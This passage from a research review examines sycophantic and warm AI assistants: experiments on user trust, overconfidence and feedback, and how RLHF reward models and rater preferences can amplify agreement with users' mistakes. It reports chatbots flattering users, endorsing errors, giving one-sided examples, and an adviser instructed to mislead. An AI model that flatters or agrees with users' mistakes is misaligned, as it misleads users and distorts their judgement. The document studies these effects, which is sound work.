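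In the third experiment, the one closest to ordinary use, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as justified, and the other as unjustified. Both were told to stay polite, respectful and empathetic, so they differed mainly in their verdict. People who talked to the agreeable chatbot felt more in the right (by 1.03 points) and were less willing to repair the relationship (by 0.49). They also rated it higher for quality (by 0.46), performance trust (0.43) and moral trust (0.45), and their intention to use it again was about 13% higher.

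Few users of the agreeable chatbot seem to have noticed its bias. They described it as objective or fair about as often as users of the critical chatbot described theirs that way. The agreeable chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than one in ten cases, so people may have felt better informed about the dispute while hearing only their own side.

All three experiments compared an assistant that sided with users to one that condemned them, so some of the gap in judgement may come from the condemnation. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that without a group that received no advice, nobody can tell how far agreement moved people from what they would have concluded alone. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval.

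The imagined disputes are useful but incomplete evidence on calibration. If the Reddit readers were right, the agreeable reply was always mistaken, and people trusted it more than the correct one. But the researchers included no disputes in which the user had behaved well, so it remains possible that people accept whatever verdict an assistant gives and like the pleasant ones better.

### How agreement makes people overconfident

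Agreement can also make people surer of themselves than they should be. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 3,285 Americans talked briefly with chatbots about gun control, abortion, immigration or healthcare. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the opposite. Sycophantic chatbots also made people more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

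The third experiment separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation. Some chatbots supplied facts for one side, while others gave no facts and only validated the person or disagreed (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, and validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. What people liked about the chatbot was therefore largely separate from what changed their minds, much as tone and verdict were in the imagined disputes.

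Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how one-sided evidence can mislead even a perfectly rational user. Suppose a user has a hypothesis, h\*, and asks a chatbot for examples that bear on it. An impartial chatbot draws its examples from the real process, so each example d has probability p(d | truth). An agreeable chatbot draws examples that fit the user's idea, with probability p(d | h\*). The user can't see which is happening and updates in the same way in both cases, using Bayes' rule:

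p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

Here p(h) is the probability the user gave a hypothesis before seeing the example. With impartial examples, belief gradually settles on the truth, provided that the user considers the true hypothesis, whereas with agreeable examples it settles on h\*, whatever that was. Batista and Griffiths prove that if many users start with different hypotheses, an agreeable example leaves their average belief in each hypothesis unchanged. Each user becomes more certain even though the group as a whole has learned nothing.

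Suppose a user is trying to work out a rule for sets of three numbers and can't decide between "even numbers" and "even numbers that go up by two". Say that 1,000 sets fit the first rule and 50 fit the second. If the chatbot picks a set at random from those that obey the real rule and offers 8-10-12, that set is 20 times as likely under the narrower rule, and the user should shift the odds accordingly. But if the chatbot picked the set to match the user's guess, the example gives no evidence about which rule is right.

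Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a version of that puzzle. Everyone saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and said how confident they were. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then gave them new examples over two more rounds. The real rule was that all three numbers must be even.

| How the chatbot behaved | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random sets of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Gave sets that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
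| Praised the person's thinking, with no instructions about examples | 11.8% |
| Gave sets that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Had no special instructions about its behaviour | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot ranked at the bottom and raised people's confidence about as much as the explicitly sycophantic ones did. Asking it to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent did not worsen the results, which suggests that the choice of examples caused the harm and the praise added little.

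This kind of sycophancy is hard to catch by looking for errors. The chatbot that confirmed people's guesses had instructions to give only sets that also obeyed the real rule, so its examples were correct. A user could check every one, find no mistakes, and conclude that the chatbot was reliable and the guess was right. Measures of overreliance that count accepted wrong answers would not detect this problem.

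Agreement doesn't always have this effect. Conlon and Schwardmann gave about 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. People first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for about three minutes or had no conversation, and then made their choice. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Yet people who talked to it ended up less attached to that leaning than people who had no conversation. The gap between those leaning in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations.

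Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had wrongly predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. It probably didn't because well over a third of the considerations it raised went against the person's leaning, and people may not have thought of these on their own. In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations and raised confidence by 0.14, so at least some of the extra confidence was deserved. Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic removed much of its moderating effect, but it still didn't leave people further apart than having no conversation did.

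The number puzzle and the 30 decisions therefore differ in how much new information came with the agreement. In the puzzle, the chatbot offered only examples, and agreement made them useless. The facts and counterarguments it offered in the decisions remained useful despite the flattering framing.

### When a sycophantic chatbot lost trust

In the studies so far, people have liked or trusted chatbots that agreed with them, at least when the flattery wasn't too obvious. *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) instead found that people trusted a sycophantic chatbot less. Its 100 participants answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. For each question they wrote down their own answer, could consult a chatbot, and then gave a final answer. They were required to use the chatbot only for the first question. Half had ordinary ChatGPT and half had a version instructed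 to agree with whatever they said. With ordinary ChatGPT, 94% used the chatbot and followed it on all three questions, compared with 58% with the sycophantic version.

The 58% is a poor measure of trust, because people who "followed" a chatbot that always agreed with them may only have stuck to their own answers. Carro examined 16 people who had followed the sycophantic version throughout without ever learning the correct answers. Their behaviour counted as complete reliance on the chatbot, but fifteen of them said that it was neither reliable nor accurate, and twelve blamed its tendency to agree with them.

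The questionnaire results were more mixed. Among people who used the sycophantic version, trust fell significantly in those who then saw the correct answers (p = .0016), but not in those who never saw them (p = .261). With about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate drop in the second. Still, seeing that the chatbot had been wrong seems to have reduced trust more than its agreement alone did.

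The sycophancy was also unusually easy to spot. Carro acknowledges that the agreement was highly exaggerated, which makes it impossible to tell whether people disliked the tone or the substance. She excluded participants whose chatbot gave accurate answers instead of sycophantic ones. Many of the remaining participants thought the behaviour was abnormal and attributed it to the customised version or to the prompt they had to type in, and most said they would keep using language models.

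### Why the results conflict

One explanation is that people can detect agreement with a factual error more easily than agreement about their own conduct. If someone guesses that Napoleon died in June and the chatbot agrees, they can find out within seconds that it was May and that the chatbot failed to give them the one thing they wanted. Someone who is told they were right to exclude a sibling from a party has nothing to look up, and already half believes it. The other person's side of the story might correct them, but the agreeable chatbots left it out. This explanation fits Carro's finding about people who saw the correct answers, and also how often people in the other experiments called a sycophantic chatbot objective or unbiased.

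The experiments also differ in what they compared sycophancy with, which may matter as much. Naveed and Fain (2026) used two comparisons in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Two versions were sycophantic, one mildly and the other strongly. The study compared these with an objective version, which was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and a version with no special instructions.

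| Experiment | Subject | Sycophantic chatbot compared with | How people rated the sycophantic one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | A critical one | More trustworthy, better quality |
| Rathje and colleagues | Politics | A disagreeable one | More enjoyable, less biased |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy opinions | An objective one | More respectful, more satisfying |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy opinions | An ordinary one | No detectable difference |
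| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 economic decisions | An ordinary one | Less useful, less enjoyable |
| Carro | Factual questions | An ordinary one | Less trustworthy |

Sycophantic chatbots did better than critical ones but no better than ordinary assistants. Ordinary assistants are already agreeable, so making them more so may have little effect. Without instructions, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on tests where 50% would be neutral. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found a similar pattern. People rated replies that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic, and their trust did not rise steadily with the level of validation. Critical replies seemed the least warm, but past a certain point more validation didn't make a reply seem any warmer.

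The choice of comparison can't explain everything, though. Even among experiments that compared a sycophantic chatbot with an ordinary assistant, sycophancy reduced trust on factual questions but had no detectable effect on trust for policy opinions, as the first explanation predicts. Both explanations probably apply. Separating them would require having the same chatbot agree equally strongly with mistakes people can check and mistakes they can't, which none of these experiments did.

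In Naveed and Fain's study, people did not place more trust in the more reliable versions of the assistant. On a factual test in which a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up right 82% of the time, against 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. Yet people trusted the objective version about half a point less than the ordinary one on a 5-point scale, and trusted the ordinary and strongly sycophantic versions about equally. The people who gave these ratings had been discussing policy opinions and never saw the factual test, so they had little chance to notice the difference in reliability. Naveed and Fain also did not vary tone separately from agreement, and the objective version may have sounded colder as well as disagreeing more. If its tone lowered trust, an honest assistant could win trust back by disagreeing more kindly,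 as friendly criticism did in the imagined disputes, but kindness would not be enough if people simply dislike disagreement.

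## Whether experience with an assistant corrects misplaced trust

Most of the chatbot experiments described so far lasted a single session, so their results may not hold once users have had time to learn. Someone who regrets following a friendly assistant's bad advice might be warier next time, and after a few weeks their trust might depend on the assistant's record, whatever its manner. Some evidence supports this. In an automation experiment, people relied less on an aid as it became less reliable, and Carro's participants lost trust in a sycophantic chatbot once they saw the correct answers.

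Users can learn from an assistant's mistakes only if they find out about them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on this. People adjusted to an AI adviser's accuracy when the researchers told them the correct answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times in a row.

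### Learning with and without feedback

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were in each answer. They got about half of them wrong. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered again.

In the first three experiments, the adviser ran on GPT-4.5 and was told to argue as persuasively as possible for the answer the researchers assigned. Over the first four conversations, a *helpful* adviser always argued for the correct answer, a *mixed* one did so half the time and an *unhelpful* one never did. Each adviser agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. In the fifth conversation, every adviser disagreed with the participant, and the table gives the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer.

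| Experiment | Final question | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the person was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One the person was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | One the person was confidently right about | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | One the person was confidently right about | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | One the person was confident about, rightly or wrongly | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

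The third experiment gives the best evidence on feedback, because the researchers assigned it at random. With feedback, people followed the helpful adviser far more often than the unhelpful one (67% against 21%). Without it, they followed the unhelpful adviser slightly more often (48% against 38%), but that gap could easily be due to chance (p = .351).

The 67% is less reassuring than it looks because the adviser's last answer in the third experiment was always wrong, and participants had been 95% confident, on average, in their own correct answer. After feedback had shown them that the helpful adviser was right four times, two thirds gave up their correct answer on its advice. Only 38% did so without feedback, and a rough calculation suggests that this difference is too large to be chance. Feedback therefore protected people from a bad adviser but made them more likely to accept a good one's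 first mistake, much as the lumberjack effect predicts.

Giving way to the helpful adviser was reasonable, though. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so someone who had just watched the adviser get four hard questions right had good reason to doubt their own answer. A user's trust can match an assistant's record very well and still lead them to accept its rare errors.

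### Knowing which answers to doubt

Feedback taught people how much to trust the adviser overall, but taught them much less about which of its answers to trust. In the first experiment, the adviser's final answer was right for about half the participants. Participants switched to its answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that was not significant. Their accuracy on the final question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after.

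People's confidence in their own answers made more difference. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record did not indicate whether it was right this time. Among people who had been 50% confident, the adviser was almost equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong. Among people who had been 90% confident, it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it was right, mainly because people who were confident and correct were harder to mislead. But people tend to consult an assistant about things they are unsure of.

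Even when people resisted false claims, they did not become warier of the adviser. Early in the third experiment, people who received no feedback accepted 81% of the true answers they had initially disagreed with and 48% of the false ones. By the last conversation, they followed the adviser that had been wrong every time at least as readily as the one that had been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

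People's ratings sometimes reflected an adviser's errors better than their behaviour did. In the first experiment, participants rated how likely they would be to follow the unhelpful adviser in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. Yet 61% had followed it on the final question, after feedback had shown it to be wrong all four times before.

Chance and the timing of the ratings explain part of this gap. People were close to guessing on the final question, with an average confidence of 21%, and the researchers estimated that about 40% of participants across the three groups would have switched by chance. Participants also rated the adviser at the end, after learning whether its last answer was right. But 61% was significantly above chance, and an adviser that is always wrong about two-option questions gives people a reason to choose the other option. People seem to have been swayed by a persuasive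 argument even though they knew the adviser's record was poor.

### Human advisers and the role of flattery

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant given the same instructions to persuade. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. Among people who disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% and the human advisers persuaded 50%.

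This comparison doesn't isolate trust in AI, because GPT-5 may have argued better than the human advisers. It wrote messages about four times as long and used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, against 13% for the humans. The human advisers often knew little about the subject and argued against their own initial answer about half the time. The researchers also didn't tell participants what kind of adviser they had, although 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed correctly.

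People already relied heavily on the adviser in the first conversation, before it had any record, so their reliance had much more room to fall after errors than to rise after successes. A helpful record took GPT-5's success rate only from 83% to 90%, which was not a significant increase. If people start out relying on ordinary assistants about as much, a warm tone may have little room to increase reliance at first. It might mainly slow the fall in reliance after mistakes.

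Jones and colleagues did not vary the adviser's tone, but they looked for features of conversations that were associated with successful persuasion. They used a language model to label all 3,563 conversations for features such as appeals to authority, mathematical arguments and flattery, meaning compliments on the person's intelligence or reasoning. When an AI adviser disagreed with someone, flattery was associated with higher odds of persuading them (odds ratio 1.55). The odds ratio was 1.83 after adjusting for the other features, and 2.49 when they considered only the adviser's first message and controlled for how the person had opened the conversation. If 60% of people would otherwise have switched, an odds ratio of 2.49 corresponds to about 79% switching.

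These figures are correlations. The adviser may have complimented people who were already coming round to its view, or people who gave thoughtful answers and were open to argument. Looking only at the first message makes this less likely, but it can't rule out unmeasured differences between people. The labels were also imprecise, since two human coders agreed only moderately on which conversations contained flattery.

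Other results suggest that flattery and friendliness explain only a small part of the persuasion. GPT-5 was highly persuasive even though it flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. Acknowledging the person's view before correcting it ("I see why you'd think that, but...") was associated with less successful persuasion, although this link disappeared when the researchers controlled for other features.

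### How far this applies to warm assistants

The experiments cannot show whether people forgive a warm assistant's errors more readily, because Jones and colleagues asked participants how likeable the adviser was but didn't make some advisers more likeable than others. When people received feedback, they rated the helpful adviser as more likeable than the unhelpful one, so accuracy can make people like an adviser. A user who both likes and relies on an assistant may therefore like it because it has usually been right.

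Warmth may slow users' learning from experience. For example, de Visser found that trust in a failing adviser fell less when the adviser was more human-like. Jones and colleagues instructed an unhelpful adviser to mislead people, and those who noticed its errors rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). A friendly manner might make users more likely to assume that errors are honest. Jones and colleagues did not test this. A test would need to give a warm adviser and a neutral one the same record of errors, with and without feedback.

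The experiments show that experience is unlikely to help without feedback. People who got none kept relying on an adviser that had been wrong every time, so they would have little chance of unlearning extra trust that came from its tone. The amount of feedback depends on the task. A programmer whose code crashes finds out at once. Financial, dietary and career advice may take months to prove right or wrong, and the outcome also depends on much else. Some historical and personal questions never get a clear answer. Users could look for feedback themselves, but in the trivia experiment checking was mostly a fixed habit.

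Learning could also be easier or harder in everyday use than in these experiments. The participants had five short conversations in one sitting and earned nothing for correct answers. People with more at stake might pay closer attention to errors. But a commercial assistant is rarely wrong four times in a row, and people learn less easily from occasional errors among many good answers.

### Three weeks of agreement

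People often return to an assistant for personal advice, where clear feedback is especially scarce. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied what happens when the assistant keeps agreeing with them. Their five studies involved 3,075 people. (Ibrahim and Hafner also worked on the warmth fine-tuning experiment.)

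In the longest study, 1,364 Americans either used no chatbot or had 12 conversations over three weeks with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views and reasoning, the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging version raised counterarguments. The researchers chose topics where easy approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

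Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. The gap between these ratings was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one, a small effect (d = 0.19 standard deviations). By the end, participants were nearly as inclined to turn to the sycophantic chatbot as to close friends and family. The difference between the versions appeared early and lasted all three weeks. It was linked to feeling understood and finding the conversations helpful, but not to feeling more certain.

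People who used the sycophantic version also had stronger intentions to act on its advice, even though that advice was arguably worse. Ibrahim and colleagues found it more self-focused and less considerate of others. Twelve conversations don't seem to have made these users suspicious. They even felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

This is still indirect evidence about calibration. The study had no answer key for personal dilemmas, and, as in Carro's experiment, people who follow a chatbot that agrees with them may only be sticking to their own plans. The neutral version may also have seemed colder than an ordinary assistant because a second pass by the model removed validating and affirming language from its replies, even though all versions had the same instructions on tone. The gap between a sycophantic assistant and a typical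 product could therefore be smaller than the one measured here.

Friends and family can correct bad advice, but people may consult them less if they feel they have already talked enough with a chatbot. In another of the five studies, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a chatbot and then imagined discussing it with someone they trusted. Those who used the sycophantic version felt more strongly that they had already talked it through (d = 0.26) and expected that making the other person understand would take more effort (d = 0.18). In the three-week study, however, users of the sycophantic version spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral version, and were only slightly less satisfied with those interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

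In the last study, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another version to say that theirs gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version more often called its advice objective. A user can therefore prefer an agreeable assistant without believing that its advice is better, so its popularity alone is not evidence of misplaced trust.

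### Four weeks with an assistant that seeks a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial that came closer to varying warmth itself. The trial recruited 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom to talk to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and half debated government policy.

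The researchers controlled the model's manner with a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that they added to its internal activity as it processed text. Adding the vector made the model more *relationship-seeking*. It joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had its own experiences and showed more interest in the user. Subtracting the vector made it cold and formal. The trial used five settings between these extremes so, unlike the earlier tone experiments, it included a truly cold assistant alongside several warmer ones.

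The table compares people who used a relationship-seeking version with those who used a colder, relationship-avoiding one. All ratings run from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Difference for relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 |
| Likeable | +5.44 |
| Helpful | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood | +10.34 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
| Reliance | +2.71 |

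Reliance rose only slightly (p = .042), and the measure needs careful interpretation. It combined two self-reports: whether people wished they could discuss problems or decisions with the AI between sessions, and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice that week. Only the second describes reliance as behaviour. The conversation topic mattered more than the AI's manner. People who discussed emotional subjects scored 8.61 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, and this gap grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth.

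The extra reliance probably did not come from better answers. People found the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful, and the model's scores on most knowledge and reasoning tests changed little across the trial's settings. But the researchers didn't record whether the advice people acted on was right, so the trial can't show whether the extra reliance improved or worsened calibration.

Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic. On a separate test, its sycophancy rose from 36.9% at a very cold setting to 88.6% at a very relationship-seeking one, though both settings were slightly more extreme than any used in the trial. Some of the effect on users may therefore have come from the model agreeing with them rather than from its warmth.

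The assistant's friendliness lost some of its appeal with experience. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points, as they grew slightly tired of the relationship-seeking versions and came to like the colder ones more. This partly supports the view that users see past a friendly manner in time. However, their judgements of helpfulness stayed much the same, and their sadness at the end of each week's conversations increased. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of growing dependence, because they would miss the assistant more while liking it less. They estimated that one extra person would fall into this group for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one.

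People liked the moderately relationship-seeking setting best and became most attached to it, while the strongest setting put some of them off. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the moderate setting, so making an ordinary assistant more effusive might do little to increase attachment, or even reduce it.

OpenAI and MIT ran another long trial in 2025, in which 981 people used different versions of a chatbot for 28 days (*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*). *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* reports mixed findings from a long randomised trial of this kind. Heavy or emotionally expressive use went with more emotional reliance and loneliness, while some people got short-term relief or company. The link with heavy use is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned versions, because people largely decide for themselves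 how much to use a chatbot, and lonely people may use it more. Emotional reliance also means needing the chatbot for comfort, which is different from accepting its factual claims.

### Whether attachment makes people rely too much

If users become attached to a friendly assistant, they might overlook its mistakes as they would a friend's. Some surveys seem to fit this idea. For example, *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites a survey of 123 users of the companion app Replika, in which those who rated their relationship with it more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. But the researchers recruited participants from online groups for companion chatbots, whose members are probably more attached than most users. The survey also can't show whether the relationship caused the dependence.

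Petrova (2025), in *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots*, reports a study suggesting that these bonds rest more on habit and trust than on deep emotional connection. If so, people may become attached to an assistant because they already trust it, rather than the other way around.

Other researchers doubt that the word "attachment" is justified. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, that found no proof of true attachment or addiction to chatbots or social robots. In psychology, attachment involves wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them in distress, using them as a secure base from which to explore, and being upset by separation. Addiction involves losing control over a habit or continuing it despite real harm. People can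 feel reassured by a chatbot, or use one every day, without being attached or addicted to it. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, notes that addiction to social chatbots has no official clinical diagnosis.

This criticism applies to some of the evidence above. Kirk and colleagues mainly measured attachment by sadness at the end of the week's conversations, which covers only one of the four functions. They also counted reliance as a sign of attachment, so the fact that both rose together doesn't show that one caused the other. But Impram and Szabo's review was not exhaustive, and it didn't pool the studies' results statistically. Stronger bonds may still form despite the lack of proof in its 12 studies, particularly among people who use companion apps for years.

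People can rely too much on an assistant without being attached to it. In a first conversation, before any bond could have formed, GPT-5 persuaded most of the people who disagreed with it. People may also be fond of an assistant and still check its arithmetic. To find out whether fondness adds to the problem, researchers would have to follow users as they grow attached and test whether they become more likely to accept the assistant's wrong answers, not just its right ones.

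## Why users' ratings reward warmth

In experiments, people often rated agreeable answers above critical ones, and about half of those who tried several versions of an assistant kept the sycophantic one. These preferences can affect other users because developers use ratings to train their models. If raters like warmth but often can't tell whether an answer is right, training can make an assistant warmer without making it more accurate. Real ratings favour accurate answers as well as agreeable and cheerful ones, though the preference for agreeable and cheerful answers is usually modest.

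### How a preference becomes training

A developer starts with preference data and trains a second model, called a *reward model* or preference model, to predict which of two answers to the same message people chose. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. A widely used formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the scores of answers A and B into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

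An answer's chance of being chosen depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance. If A is one point ahead, its chance is 73%, and if it is two points ahead, 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The assistant then writes answers to many messages, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). It strengthens any quality that raises the score, whether accuracy or charm.

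As a hypothetical example, suppose raters give an answer two points if they can see it is correct and one point if it is warm. They compare a plain right answer with a warm wrong one. If they can check the facts, the right answer is a point ahead, and they choose the wrong one 27% of the time. If they can't, both answers look equally likely to be correct, so the warm one is a point ahead and they choose it 73% of the time.

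If raters can check the answers to only 30% of the questions, they choose the warm wrong answer over the plain right one in 59% of all comparisons. A reward model trained on those choices scores the warm wrong answer 0.37 points higher, even though the raters care twice as much about correctness as about warmth.

Further training can turn this slight preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of RLHF that changes the probability of each answer as follows:

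new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × r)

Here β is how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the original model's behaviour. Suppose the original model gives the warm wrong answer 20% of the time and the plain right one 80% of the time. Training raises the share of wrong answers to 27% with β = 1 and to 62% with β = 5.

However, warmth need not displace accuracy. The same raters would prefer a warm right answer to a warm wrong one 61% of the time, so training should favour the right one if the model can produce it. The danger is greatest when the truth is unwelcome, or when the model doesn't know the answer but can still sound kind. Raters also reward warmth on every question, but correctness only when they can recognise it.

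Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. For each factual question in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

The researchers then generated several replies to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic when the reward model scored endorsement higher than correction, and less sycophantic when it scored correction higher. Training on preferences can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it, depending on what the reward model has learned.

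### What raters reward

The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), which analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset that Anthropic collected from crowd workers. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers used these labels to predict which answer people had preferred.

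Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made people more likely to prefer an answer. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points, so agreement was one modest influence among several.

Sharma and colleagues also tested replies to 266 common misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favoured sycophancy because the bare correction gave no explanation. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but the sycophantic reply still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Crowd workers also preferred explained corrections overall, but less reliably on harder misconceptions.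 They could not look anything up, so their ratings fit the idea that raters reward accuracy mainly when they can recognise it.

Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in its analysis of three preference datasets, using a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer supported it. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer was the more supportive one minus how often it was the less supportive one.

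| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd workers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public website) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally supportive. Much of the preference for support came from cases where the user was right, which weakens the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them. But Chatbot Arena users strongly favoured support for invalid claims about morals and relationships, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured correction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even well-deserved approval can teach a model the broader lesson that agreeing with users earns reward.

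Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the message also rates the answers, because that person may share any mistake in the message. This would be a particular problem for thumbs-up buttons, since people usually use them to rate replies to their own messages. The three datasets differ in too many ways to test the conjecture.

Replacing human raters with AI judges can leave the problem in place. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony instructions rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with judges that favoured either one of these values or its opposite.

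Emphasising any of the 20 values the researchers selected produced more inappropriate agreement, by an average of 3 percentage points (39.9% against 36.9%). For supportiveness, the gap was 6 points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 values chosen at random gave mixed results. The experiment shows that a kind-sounding instruction can accidentally reward sycophancy, but not how often this happens in practice.

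An explicit rule against sycophancy may not prevent a reward model from rewarding it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of Gemma, a Google model, which had followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, yet the reward model gave it a positive weight.

These studies mostly concern agreement, not friendliness. Shi and colleagues provide more direct evidence on warmth. They also tried reinforcement learning centred on empathy, and their models became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and at staying honest about their own beliefs. Rewarding a warm manner can therefore make a model less accurate, at least when the reward does nothing to preserve accuracy.

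### Votes on public rankings

Public rankings provide much more data on what people like. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a message, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which scores each model rather than each answer. LMSYS, which ran the site, reported in *Does style matter?* (2024) that the ranking changed once it adjusted for answer length and formatting.

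*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extended the adjustment to emojis and tone. A Google model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers, which were enthusiastic and highly encouraging, beat neutral answers 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. After the adjustment, the expressive models Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental fell in the ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

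The 64% figure doesn't show how much tone alone helps, because the cheerful answers may also have been better in other ways. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to people who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Voters seem to like a tone that suits their request, whether or not it is kind, and a dry tone often doesn't suit it.

A French study casts doubt on the view that style merely distorts ratings. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. The analysis controlled for which model wrote the answer and for other features of style. When an answer's lead over the other answer on a feature grew by one standard deviation, its odds of winning rose by 11% for bold text, 17% for a more varied vocabulary and only 3% for emojis, the feature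 closest to warmth.

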